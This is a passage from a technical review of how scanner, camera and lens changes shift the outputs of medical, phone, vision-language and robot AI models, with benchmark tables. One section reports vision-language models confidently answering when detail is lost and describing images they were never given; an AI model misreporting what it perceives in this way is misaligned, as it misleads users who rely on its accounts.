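Normalisation is meant to make images from different machines look alike before they reach the model. In the simplest form, software adjusts the average and spread of each colour or grey value to match the training images. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* reports that Transpara, another commercial mammography AI, evens out image intensity in this way. The method corrects an overall change in brightness, contrast or tint. It can't undo a change in sharpening, which alters the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it would probably not have prevented the jump in Aberdeen if sharpness was the cause. In pathology, it can also remove useful information. Tissue packed with tumour cells takes up more of the dark stain, and giving every slide the same average colour weakens that sign.

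Varied training data does not always prevent large score shifts. Mia had trained on images from four manufacturers, and iCAD reports training ProFound AI on about six million images from more than 100 sites, but both AIs still had large shifts in their scores. Google's AI also trained on images from several manufacturers. It performed about equally well on Hologic, GE and Siemens machines overall, but not on the newer Hologic model. None of these studies retrained the same AI on less varied images for comparison, so the variety may have prevented even larger shifts.

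Some developers train a separate model for each manufacturer. *Development and evaluation of artificial intelligence tools to estimate volumetric breast density* did so because the images and the amount of data differ so much between manufacturers. It also provides formulas for converting the models' outputs and warns against applying one risk threshold to the raw values from all machines. Separate models account for differences between manufacturers, but a scanner software update can still shift a model's scores.

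Contrastive fine-tuning trains a network on pairs of scans showing the same piece of tissue from two scanners. Training penalizes differences between the two sets of features. It also penalizes features that are too similar for different pieces of tissue, since otherwise the network could avoid the first penalty by giving every image the same features. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* used such a method for predicting a mutation in lung cancer from slides. The predictions carried over better between scanners and were at least as accurate as before. The 2026 paper on stain and scanner bias applies the idea to foundation models without needing diagnoses, which makes the training data much easier to collect. In both cases, the people who developed the method also tested it. The network learns to ignore only the differences present in its training pairs, so a new scanner or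 a software update requires new pairs.

Setting the AI's decision threshold locally is the remedy with the best evidence from routine screening, but it depends on the AI still ranking cases well. The threshold has to be reset after every relevant update, and the new threshold may itself need approval, although US rules let manufacturers get some planned changes to medical AI approved in advance. Kelly and colleagues expect that thresholds can compensate for moderate changes in how a machine produces images, but that large changes may require retraining.

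Before choosing among these remedies, a hospital has to know that something changed. In Aberdeen, the software version was stored with every image, but nobody looked at it until the recall rate had jumped. Mackenzie and colleagues point out that manufacturers store such settings in different places, often as codes without a key, and that a hospital sometimes can't reverse an update. Updating one unit first and comparing the AI's scores with those from the other units for a few weeks is therefore safer. Aberdeen had this comparison by accident because its units were updated at different times.

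## The same scene through different phones and cameras

Any number of phones can photograph the same still object, so researchers can test phones as they test pathology scanners, keeping the scene, the light and the model fixed.

### Five phones in front of one screen

*Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (Cidon, Pergament and colleagues, 2020) describes an early systematic test of this kind. The researchers mounted an iPhone XR, a Samsung Galaxy S10 and phones from LG, HTC and Motorola in front of a computer screen in a darkened room. The screen showed pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks, and an app on each phone photographed them from five angles. MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, then classified all 68,125 photos using the same weights.

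Accuracy ranged only from 59% to 64% across the phones. But for 14% to 17% of the pictures, the network was right on at least one phone's photo and clearly wrong on at least one other's. Cidon and colleagues call this share the instability. Instability leaves out pictures that the network got wrong on every phone, even if the wrong labels differed, because it is hard to say which wrong label is worse.

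An invented example shows how two phones can be equally accurate and still lead to different answers. Both photograph the same 100 scenes:

| | Right on phone B | Wrong on phone B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on phone A | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong on phone A | 10 | 30 |

Each phone has an accuracy of 60%, but the instability is 20%. If a is the share of scenes that the model gets right only on phone A, and b the share it gets right only on phone B, then

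difference in accuracy = a − b

instability = a + b

If accuracy is 60% on both phones, the instability could be anywhere from 0 to 80%. A developer who compares only accuracies would conclude that switching from phone A to phone B changes nothing, even though ten scenes that used to work now fail. Each additional phone adds another chance of a contradictory answer, so instability measured across five phones isn't comparable with instability measured across two.

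Even photos from the same phone can get different labels. The Galaxy S10 took two photos of a water bottle about a second apart without anyone touching it, and the network labelled one "bubble" and the other "water bottle". This happened much less often than disagreements between different phones. On most unstable pictures the network's confidence was low, and about equally low for right and wrong answers, so a little noise could change the label. In a noticeable minority, though, its confidence was very high on one phone's photo and low on another's.

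### From light to pixels

Some of the variation comes from light arriving as individual photons. If a pixel receives N photons on average, the count typically varies by √N, which is 10% of 100 photons but only 1% of 10,000. Small sensors and dim rooms therefore give noisier pictures. Exposure depends on the size of the lens opening and how long the shutter stays open, and the ISO setting determines how strongly the camera amplifies the signal. Noise hides dark details when there is too little light, while too much light makes bright areas reach the sensor's maximum and turn uniformly white.

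The camera's processor then corrects the white balance and fills in the colours, since each pixel on a typical sensor measures only red, green or blue. To sharpen the picture, it exaggerates the difference between each pixel and its surroundings:

sharpened = I + k (I − I_blurred)

At an edge between grey values of 80 and 110, where the blurred value is 95, sharpening with k = 0.5 changes the values to 72.5 and 117.5. The difference grows from 30 to 45, and sharpening also amplifies noise. Two manufacturers can choose different values of k, and both pictures will look fine to people.

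JPEG compression splits the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, usually rounding the fine patterns most. A program that opens the file converts these patterns back into pixel values, and two programs can round slightly differently.

Cidon and colleagues varied some of these steps separately:

| What changed | Accuracy | Instability |
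|---|---|---|
| Software that turns sensor data into a picture (ImageMagick or Adobe Photoshop) | 54.8% and 50.0% | 14.1% |
| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP or HEIF) | 53.9–55.2% | 9.7% |
| JPEG quality (100, 85 or 50) | 54.0–54.5% | 7.6% |
| Phone that opens and classifies the same files | Not reported | 0.64% |

Image processing had the largest effect. The lower accuracy with Photoshop explains only part of the 14.1%, because by the formulas above, the network was right only with ImageMagick on about 9.5% of the photos and right only with Photoshop on about 4.7%. Compression caused fewer contradictions and hardly changed the accuracy, which was slightly higher at the lowest JPEG quality than at the highest.

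The last row came from five other phones and a different set of photos. The Huawei and Xiaomi phones decoded the JPEG files into slightly different pixel values than the other phones did. With PNG files, which store pixel values exactly, all the contradictions disappeared, so the phones' processors made no measurable difference in this test.

It is less certain that image processing caused most of the disagreement in the original experiment. The two programs only stand in for the phones' own processors, which nobody outside the manufacturers can examine step by step. The programs also differ in several ways at once, so the test doesn't separate the effects of colour processing and sharpening. When the researchers converted raw sensor data from the iPhone and the Samsung in the same way, instability fell by only 11.5% on average. If processing and compression were the main causes, it should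 have fallen much further. Cidon and colleagues suggest that the phones may already partly process their "raw" files. Differences in lens, sensor and exposure could also explain the remaining instability.

### Changing the light and the camera settings

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, kept the camera the same and changed its settings. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet photographs on a large screen in a dark room and took 202,000 pictures of them, with the ceiling lamps on or off and at different ISO values, shutter speeds and apertures. Unlike ImageNet-C, the resulting collection, ImageNet-ES, contains only changes captured through a real lens and sensor.

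| Model | Parameters | Original pictures | Automatic exposure | Average of all manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5 million | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 632 million | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2-g | 1.1 billion | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

With the best setting, EfficientNet-B0 was more accurate than OpenCLIP-h with automatic exposure, although OpenCLIP-h has about 120 times as many parameters. But Baek and colleagues picked the best setting after seeing the results on the test pictures. A real camera would have to find the best setting for the current light in advance. With some manual settings, switching the lamps on or off changed a model's accuracy by as much as 18 points.

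The researchers attribute the poor results with automatic exposure to camera makers designing it for human viewers. Some pictures from the best settings were so pale that people struggled to recognise the object, while some from the worst settings were easier for people to read. A glowing screen in a dark room is also an unusual scene for an exposure meter, so the loss may be smaller with ordinary objects. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) introduced a later collection that addresses this weakness. The collection uses printed pictures, which reflect the light in the room, under six kinds of lighting, according to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025).

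### Real objects and nearly identical pictures

For *SNAP*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) arranged two to five objects of one kind, such as cups or keyboards, on a table in each of 100 scenes and took 37,558 pictures with one Canon camera. The light was either as bright as an overcast day or as dim as twilight. They tested 23 image classifiers, 16 object detectors and 13 vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures.

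Different settings can produce equally bright pictures, because to a good approximation

brightness ∝ shutter time × ISO / (f-number)²

where a larger f-number means a smaller lens opening. At the same f-number, 1/60 second at ISO 100 and 1/250 second at ISO 400 give almost the same brightness, but the second picture is noisier because the sensor collected only a quarter of the light. This allowed Kotseruba and Tsotsos to measure the effect of wrong exposure separately from the effect of barely visible differences.

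Wrong exposure lowered the accuracy of every model. Classifiers lost more accuracy on dark pictures, while detectors lost more on bright ones. The detectors mainly failed to recognise objects, but they still located the ones they found fairly well. Models did best near the exposure the camera would have chosen automatically. This suggests that the poor results with automatic exposure in ImageNet-ES were partly due to the screen in the dark room.

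Even the five best classifiers gave inconsistent results for nearly 10% of the groups of pictures that showed the same scene at the same brightness. For some models the share was over 20%. Kotseruba and Tsotsos call a group inconsistent if the standard deviation of the results is larger than their mean. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and the model is right on a share p of the group, this ratio is

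√(p(1 − p)) / p = √((1 − p) / p)

which exceeds 1 only when p is below one half. A group in which the model is right eight times out of ten therefore counts as consistent. The share of groups with at least one contradiction is probably higher than the published figures.

### Training on pictures from real cameras

Distorting the training pictures in software is the usual way to make a network more robust, but it had mixed results with real cameras in tests by Baek and colleagues. Fine-tuning ResNet-50 with mild distortions, such as colour changes, raised its accuracy on ImageNet-ES slightly, from 49.6% to 50.4%. Adding stronger distortions raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4% but lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-ES to 49.1%. Replacing half of the training pictures with real captures, and using no distortions, gave 55.8% on ImageNet-ES and 51.8% on ImageNet-C. A ready-made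 ResNet-50 trained with the strong distortions beat the plain one by 11 points on average across the manual settings, but it had also trained on a larger collection of pictures, so the distortions may not explain the gain. A better score on digital corruptions therefore doesn't guarantee better results with a real camera.

Cidon and colleagues trained MobileNetV2 directly for consistency. Their training loss has two parts:

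L = L₀ + α L_s

L₀ penalises wrong labels, L_s penalises differences between the network's outputs for two versions of a picture, and α sets the weight of L_s. Ordinary fine-tuning on Samsung photos left an instability of 7.2% between the Samsung and the iPhone. Instability fell to 3.9% when training used a matching iPhone photo for every Samsung photo, and to 4.2% with only ten iPhone photos per class. The paper claims a reduction of up to 75%, apparently measured against the original network. The best reduction relative to ordinary fine-tuning is 46%.

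Simulated phone processing, which randomly changed colour, contrast, brightness and JPEG quality, reached 4.5% without any iPhone photos. Digital distortions can therefore work if they resemble the differences between the phones. The test covered only two phones and five kinds of object, so it doesn't show how well the network would work with a new phone.

### Larger models and more varied pictures

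Larger models seem to depend less on the camera than small, old ones like MobileNetV2 and ResNet-50, though they still depend on it somewhat. This may be because they have trained on hundreds of millions or billions of web pictures from many devices. With automatic exposure in ImageNet-ES, DINOv2-g lost 10 points compared with the original pictures, whereas ResNet-50 lost 54. In SNAP, every classifier with more than 80% accuracy had at least 200 million parameters and had trained on at least 400 million pictures. One of the largest was right on more than 70% of pictures that were almost completely black or white.

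But even the best of these models were still inconsistent on nearly identical pictures. The training data may partly explain this. Kotseruba and Tsotsos examined the camera settings stored with pictures in 13 widely used collections. Only about 45 million of the 1.3 billion pictures had complete information. Most of those were taken in automatic modes, and a few common settings dominated. A larger collection may therefore mainly add more well-exposed pictures.

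Tests of vision-language models also give little reason to rely on model size alone for robustness. *VLM-RobustBench* found no simple relationship between robustness and the number of parameters in 11 open models. A severe loss of brightness lowered their accuracy by only 1.6 points on average, but a mild distortion resembling textured glass lowered it by 8.1. Resampling (changing the number of pixels) and geometric distortions lowered accuracy by up to 34 points. *BRUCE* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) used blurred, rotated, cropped and low-contrast pictures of chemistry and mathematics problems, and found that high accuracy on clean pictures did not reliably predict robustness. Both benchmarks simulate the faults, so they are only indirect evidence about real phones.

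Whether vision-language models answer more accurately than people depends heavily on the exposure. In SNAP, 43 people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and answered 66% of the questions correctly. Four models matched or exceeded that, and the best reached 77%. People's average was low mainly because they could only guess on nearly black pictures. At the best exposure, people reached 89%, compared with 80% for the best model, and they did better than nearly all the models on overexposed pictures.

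### Online services that shrink the photo

A phone with more megapixels doesn't necessarily give an online model more detail. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) tested current services and found that Claude receives a 4,000 by 3,000 pixel photo at about 2,212 by 1,659. OpenAI's default setting keeps the photos it accepts at full size but rejects very large ones, including those at 7,680 by 4,320.

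In a test of how much detail survives resizing, models read random five-character codes in images of different sizes. To read half the codes, Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed letters 4.2 pixels high (0.41% of the image's width) in an image 1,024 pixels wide, and 12 pixels high (0.15%) in one 8,000 pixels wide. An image nearly eight times as wide therefore let the model read letters only 2.7 times smaller relative to its width. The model's provider can also change how it resizes images while the phone stays the same.

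Vohra and Xu also asked 601 questions about small objects in large photos. Sending an overview with up to nine enlarged sections raised the accuracy of two Claude and two Gemini models by 11.1 to 14.5 points. Even on photos that Claude received at full size, accuracy rose by 5.3 points for Sonnet and 12.2 for the smaller Haiku, so shrinking the photos was only part of the problem.

### Whether models admit that they cannot see

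Each of the 601 questions offered "not enough detail" as an answer. Vohra and Xu looked at the questions that a model answered correctly with the enlarged sections but not with the whole photo, which had probably lost the necessary detail. With the whole photo, the Claude and Gemini models chose "not enough detail" in about half of these cases. The Gemini models instead gave a wrong answer with a stated confidence of at least 70 out of 100 in 43% to 48% of all these cases, compared with 5% to 9% for the Claude models.

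The format of the question matters too. None of the seven models often claimed to have read a printed code that was far too small to read. Vohra and Xu think much of Gemini's different behaviour arises because a multiple-choice question always offers a plausible guess. In SNAP, some models returned "unanswerable" for nearly black pictures, but not consistently. Declining to answer more often isn't necessarily better. On *VB* (2026), a benchmark about what is visible in an image, GPT-5 declined to answer 78 of 300 items and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 14, yet Gemini had the higher overall score.

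A model whose accuracy doesn't drop on degraded pictures may be answering from context. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) blurred pictures step by step until no outlines remained. On one of their twelve benchmarks, the three small open models never changed about half their answers, and more than 90% of those unchanged answers were correct. The benchmark has yes-or-no questions, so some answers may have survived by chance or because large patches of colour were still informative. Even so, a good score on degraded pictures is weak evidence that a model can still detect the relevant detail.

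The same paper used sharp pictures with an unexpected change, such as an ostrich with three legs. One model gave the right count for 138 of 197 normal pictures but for only 6 of the altered ones. Zhou and colleagues read out the model's intermediate layers and found strong signs of the correct count in about half of the cases where it gave the familiar number. In these cases, the information was in the picture and the model had encoded it, but didn't use it in the answer. Leading models have a similar weakness. In *MissingBench-Verified* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised 98.3% of the essential parts in the original images but got only 44.1% right after those parts were edited out.

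Some models even describe images they were never given. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did this confidently more than 60% of the time on average. So a detailed description doesn't show that the camera or the upload worked.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace this to training. With Q for the question, V for the picture and A for the answer, the best model that ignores the picture has a higher training loss than the best model that uses it, by

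I(A; V | Q)

This is the information the picture adds once the question is known. If nearly every ostrich in the training data has two legs, a picture of an ostrich adds almost no information about the answer to a question about its legs. The usual training data also contain no blank or mismatched pictures, so the model never learns to decline to answer when it gets one.

The researchers added blank and mismatched pictures to the training data, with a refusal as the correct answer. Across 15 training runs on ten models, the share of such pictures that the models answered as if they were valid fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. In four runs of one model, however, it also declined to answer on 3.5% to 25% of valid pictures. The tests didn't include blurred or badly exposed pictures, so they don't show whether the models would also decline when a phone delivers a poor picture of the right scene.

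## Robots whose camera is moved, replaced or dirtied

A robot arm that uses camera images to choose its movements can move wrongly when the camera changes. Many arms have one camera on a stand beside the table and another on the wrist. The images change when someone knocks the stand, moves the arm to another bench, or replaces a broken camera with one that has a different lens. A person steering the arm by video would soon adapt, but a learned controller may fail at a task it did almost perfectly the day before.

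### From a picture to a movement

A robot's policy is the learned component that controls it. To train one, people steer the robot's arm through a task, often around a hundred times, while software records the camera's pictures and the arm's movements. Training then adjusts the policy until it can reproduce the movements from the pictures. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy built on a network already trained on large collections of pictures and text, so it also accepts written instructions.

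In use, the policy receives the current picture, the instruction and usually the arm's position from its joint sensors. It returns a short series of movements, each specifying how far the gripper should shift and turn and whether it should open or close. The arm carries out some of them, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats.

The picture shows the scene from the camera, but the movements are usually in coordinates measured from the robot's base. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, trace the dependence on the camera to the conversion between the two. If a point has position p_c relative to the camera and p_b relative to the base, then

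p_b = R p_c + τ

where R describes how the camera is turned and τ where it stands. For a movement from one point to another, τ drops out:

Δp_b = R Δp_c

If the camera stays in place during all the demonstrations, the rotation R from the camera's coordinates to the robot's is the same in every example, and the policy learns it along with the skill without being given it explicitly. If the camera later turns, the policy still applies the old R. With the camera 15° off, a 10 cm movement would end about 2.6 cm from where it should. The policy gets a new picture every few steps and may be able to correct such errors, if it can still interpret the picture.

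The robot's model also adapts to its lens during training. A point X to the side of the camera's axis, at distance Z, appears at f X / Z in the picture, where f is the focal length. If a replacement lens has a 10% longer focal length, a cup 20 cm off the axis appears where one 22 cm off at the same distance used to. Camera models also differ in colour and sharpening.

Policies can also learn to infer the camera's position from the table and floor. In *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained policies on simulated tasks with many camera positions. In one version the robot always stood in the same place on the table, and in another its place varied. A standard policy did worse on all six tasks in the second version, where it could no longer use the table and floor to locate the camera relative to the robot. A policy that relies on these cues could therefore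 fail after someone moves the arm along the bench, even if the camera hasn't moved.

### What a turn of two degrees does

A camera one metre from a cup turns by 2° on its stand. The cup now appears where an object to one side of it would have appeared before, at a distance of

1 m × tan 2° ≈ 3.5 cm

If a robot's camera is turned sideways by 2° and the robot doesn't correct for it, the robot will misjudge the position of a cup 1 m away by about 3.5 cm. A gripper that opens to 8 cm has only 1.5 cm to spare on each side of a 5 cm cup, so a finger comes down on the cup. A 10° turn gives an error of nearly 18 cm. The 2° turn is much less noticeable in the picture. With a 60° field of view and an image 224 pixels wide, a common input size for these models, it shifts the middle of the picture by about seven pixels.

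The 3.5 cm error is a worst case, which occurs only if the policy has learned to go to a fixed place in the robot's coordinates for each place the cup appears in the picture. The gripper appears in the same picture and shifts with the cup, so a policy that steered by the gap between them would hardly be affected.

Evidence suggests that some policies do work largely like this. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that several models coped well with extra objects on the table but failed much more often when the target object itself had moved. In another test, when the instruction was changed to name the tomato sauce instead of the butter, the model still picked up the butter, as in its demonstrations.

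Moving the camera sideways is harder to correct than turning it. A pure turn shifts and slightly distorts the whole picture, and software can undo this as long as the objects remain in view. A sideways move of 5 cm changes the direction to an object by 2.9° if the object is one metre away but by only 1.4° if it is two metres away, so no single shift of the picture can reverse it.

### Ten models in LIBERO-Plus

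LIBERO is a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a plate. Leading models complete more than 95% of them, but the test conditions are almost the same as in training. Fei and colleagues varied 40 of these tasks one factor at a time, generating about 2,000 variants for each of seven factors.

| Factor | Size of the change |
|---|---|
| Camera | 1.01 to 2 times as far away, or moved by 15° to 75° on a sphere around the scene, or turned in place by 2° to 10° |
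| Starting pose | Joint angles changed by 0.1 to 0.5, probably in radians |
| Light | Different colour, direction, highlights or shadows |
| Background | Different walls, floor or table surface |
| Image noise | Five levels of motion blur, focus blur, zoom blur, fog or textured glass |
| Layout | Extra objects, or the target moved |
| Instruction | Reworded by a language model |

They tested ten models. The numbers below are the percentages of tasks completed.

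| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Light | Background | Noise | Layout | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 | 26.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 | 81.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT_w (no wrist camera) | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 | 73.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT_m (trained on all task groups) | 97.6 | 57.9 | 30.6 | 91.6 | 83.6 | 76.3 | 73.2 | 83.6 |
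| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 | 61.0 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 | 63.3 |
| Nora | 87.9 | 4.0 | 41.1 | 31.0 | 50.5 | 17.6 | 63.9 | 67.0 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 0.3 | 30.2 | 29.4 | 14.5 | 12.2 | 39.4 | 44.2 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 | 71.8 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 80.1 |

Camera changes lowered the ten models' success rates by an average of 62 percentage points and a different starting pose lowered them by 60, compared with 30 for changes in light and 23 for changes in the background. A model's success rate without any changes is a poor guide to its robustness. UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT_w both completed about 95% of the unchanged tasks, but after camera changes UniVLA completed 4.3% and OpenVLA-OFT_w 16.8%.

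Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, which fits a 2° turn but hardly a camera that has swung 75° around the table or stands twice as far away. The camera scores pool all of these changes, so they don't show how much a 2° turn alone would lower the success rate. The benchmark's five difficulty levels don't show this either, because they depend on how many of four models solved a task, not on how far the camera moved.

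A moved camera may also have a dirty or badly focused lens. OpenVLA-OFT completed 57.3% of tasks after a camera move and 71.5% with image noise. With both, it completed 36.7%, compared with the about 42% expected if the two effects were independent.

Newer models do better with moved cameras, though most still have trouble. π0.5, the successor to π0, scores 72.0% on the camera part of the benchmark, up from 13.8% for π0. The released benchmark leaves out tasks that most models solved, so its scores differ slightly from those in the table. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a model called ABot-M0 scored 94.9% under changed light and 94.1% with new backgrounds, but 65.7% with changed cameras and 60.8% from new starting poses. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes a policy that also learns to predict how the scene will change. The policy completed 98.2% of the unchanged tasks and 60.9% of those with a changed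 camera.

### Trials with real arms

Trials on real robots are much smaller than simulated ones, but some report results for each distance or angle. In *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, a Franka arm did five household tasks, such as wiping a table and putting a cup in a bowl. The researchers used no wrist camera and rotated the external camera around the robot's base by up to 15°, the range they consider typical of disturbances in daily use. Each figure below averages 300 attempts, so its margin of error is at most about six percentage points.

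| Camera rotated by | π0 | π0 with CamVLA | GR00T N1.7 | GR00T N1.7 with CamVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 63.3% | 79.0% | 64.7% | 80.7% |
| 5° | 53.3% | 68.0% | 52.0% | 72.3% |
| 10° | 39.3% | 55.3% | 35.7% | 53.0% |
| 15° | 16.0% | 29.3% | 14.7% | 33.0% |

The success rates of both standard models fell by 10 to 13 points at 5° and by about three quarters at 15°, although the models had trained on demonstrations from five camera positions. The researchers' own method, CamVLA, predicts movements in the camera's coordinates, estimates R from the picture, and combines the two. It raised success at every angle, including 0°, but success still fell by about as many points between 0° and 15° as it did without CamVLA.

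In *CoRe-VLA*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) moved the external camera much further, by up to 1.6 metres, and always pointed it back at the middle of the table. Their UR7e arm also had a wrist camera, which they did not change. The last column shows their remedy, which redraws the picture as the original camera would have taken it.

| Camera moved by | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT | GR00T | π0.5 with redrawn picture |
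|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 96.7% | 90.0% | 83.3% | 93.3% |
| 0.4 m | 66.7% | 46.7% | 36.7% | 93.3% |
| 0.8 m | 50.0% | 30.0% | 26.7% | 93.3% |
| 1.2 m | 23.3% | 26.7% | 10.0% | 83.3% |
| 1.6 m | 13.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 83.3% |

Each figure is based on about 30 attempts, which leaves a margin of error of up to 18 points, but the decline is far larger. More surprisingly, the arm usually still grasped something properly but did the wrong thing for the state of the task. In one task, it had to open a basket's lid and then put a tape measure inside. With the camera moved, it picked up the tape measure while the lid was still closed. At 1.6 metres, π0.5 made such errors in 77% of all its attempts. An operator who only checked whether the arm could still grip things would miss the problem.

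### Comparing the remedies

Training with varied camera positions helped a great deal in simulation. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT_m further on more than 20,000 successful runs with changed cameras, lights, backgrounds and other factors. Its success rate with changed cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. The camera angles in training differed from those in the test by only 5°, so this is strong evidence only for camera positions near those used in training. The training data did not include changed starting poses, and success with those rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

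The spacing and number of training views strongly affect how well a policy copes with a moved camera. In simulations in *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, π0 completed 33.2% of tasks from new positions when its training views were 15° apart, but 16.8% when they were 45° apart. In *Multi-Camera View Scaling for Data-Efficient Robot Imitation Learning* (2026), which used 25 demonstrations of one task, the success rate of a policy trained on a single view fell from 54% to 5–7% with two other cameras, whereas a policy trained on five views achieved 66% and 77%.

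Some tasks remain difficult for real robots even after training on varied views. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tested a method that also trains the policy to produce the same movement for different views of a scene. With the camera in a position absent from training, the arm closed a laptop lid in all 30 attempts but completed a task with a headphone stand in only 14 of 30, compared with 5 of 30 after ordinary training on mixed views. The headphones need precise alignment, and a single image often leaves their distance from the camera unclear.

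A second remedy is to measure the camera's position and give it to the policy. Jiang and colleagues did this by adding six numbers to every pixel, describing the line in space along which its light arrived. Three give the line's direction d, and the other three, p × d for any point p on the line, fix its location. Average success over six simulated tasks rose from 25% to 35% for one policy, from 17% to 28% for a second and from 31% to 43% for a third. Without this information, a policy needed several times as many training cameras to do equally well. Success also rose on all three tasks tested on a real UR5 arm, though with only 21 attempts per setting.

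This remedy depends on the measurement staying correct. *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies* (2026) likewise assumes calibrated cameras both in training and in use. If someone bumps the camera after calibration, the policy receives a wrong camera position as well as a changed image. Even with the correct position, CamVLA scored only 26.3% when training views were 45° apart, compared with 21.2% using its own estimate, because the scene looked too different from the new angle.

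In a direct comparison in LIBERO-Plus, OpenVLA-OFT completed 59.7% of tasks after changes to the external camera, while a version without a wrist camera completed 16.8%. When Fei and colleagues replaced the external picture with black, three models with wrist cameras still completed between 43% and 67% of tasks. The comparison favours the wrist camera, though, because only the external camera moved. In real-world trials by Pan and colleagues, the wrist camera's close view of the tape measure is enough for grasping it but may not show that the lid is closed. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* lists a displaced wrist camera as an open problem.

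A few new demonstrations can be surprisingly effective. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, gave π0.5 a single demonstration per task from the new viewpoint. They left the model's weights alone and trained only a scale γ and a shift β for each of the visual features F:

F̂ = (1 + γ) ⊙ F + β

Learning these roughly 4,000 numbers raised success from 48.5% to 87.1%. Adjusting 4.7 million parameters in the visual part brought it to 90.8%. The correction resembles recomputing an image classifier's stored means and variances, and its success suggests that the model could still do the tasks but was receiving distorted features. The result comes from simulation, and each new camera position requires new demonstrations, so someone must first notice that the camera has moved.

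Redrawing the picture from the original camera's viewpoint needs no new demonstrations and has the best results on a real arm, at least for large moves. Pan and colleagues use a depth camera, turn each pixel into a coloured point in space, and project the points onto the original view. A small network then repairs colours and texture. In their trials, the extra steps raised the computing time from 244 to 478 milliseconds. The method works only if the camera's movement is known, and it can't recover surfaces hidden from the new position. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) also adapts the view without retraining the policy. If someone has merely knocked the camera, putting it back using marks on the stand and an old reference picture is easier than any of these methods.

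### Dirt and cracks in the video used for navigation

None of these trials with real arms tested a dirty lens. The closest evidence concerns a different task, simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), in which software works out where a moving robot is. The software finds distinctive points in the video, follows them from frame to frame, and uses their shifts to calculate how the camera has moved, while also building a map of the points.

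*SLAM Adversarial Lab* (Hefny, Dantu and Ko, 2026) added faults to real recordings and measured how far the camera's calculated path strayed from the true one. It drew lens particles as dark, soft-edged spots that stay on the same pixels throughout. These look more like dried mud in shade than sunlit dirt. A separate program simulated cracks spreading from a blow to the glass.

| Fault | Light | Moderate | Heavy | Severe |
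|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles on the lens | 15 | 40 | 80 | 150 |
| Force of the blow / force needed to break the glass (newtons) | 300 / 400 | 400 / 350 | 500 / 300 | 600 / 250 |

On an indoor recording, the errors at the severe level were as follows:

| Method | Clean lens | Particles | Cracks | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORB-SLAM3 | 1.0 cm | 6.0 cm | 17.1 cm | 17.7 cm |
| MASt3R-SLAM | 1.7 cm | 2.2 cm | 8.8 cm | 10.5 cm |
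| DROID-SLAM | 11.4 cm | 12.1 cm | 10.9 cm | 9.7 cm |

No method lost track of its position because of particles or cracks alone. DROID-SLAM's error changed least, but with a clean lens it was already about ten times that of ORB-SLAM3. ORB-SLAM3 remained more accurate even with severe soiling, and only cracks made it less accurate than DROID-SLAM. The comparison isn't quite even, because ORB-SLAM3 also had depth measurements, while the others had only a single ordinary camera.

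ORB-SLAM3 finds its points with hand-written rules, whereas the other two use trained networks, so learned components are not the only ones sensitive to a damaged lens. Cracks do more harm than particles, possibly because their sharp lines stay in the same place in the picture, like points on an object moving with the robot.

On 200 outdoor frames from a car, severe soiling raised error by only 1% for ORB-SLAM3 and 2% for GigaSLAM, but by 33% for a third method, S3PO-GS. The effect of the same number of particles therefore depends on the scene as well as the method.

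The errors often jump instead of growing steadily. Indoors, ORB-SLAM3's error stayed below 1.2 cm with up to 80 particles but rose to 6 cm with 150. Complete failures occurred only with other faults. ORB-SLAM3 lost track in simulated fog at night, and Photo-SLAM did when half the frames were missing. Hefny and colleagues used bisection to find the visibility at which ORB-SLAM3 breaks down in night fog. Its error was 0.3 metres when visibility was 24 metres, and 28 metres when visibility was 21 metres.

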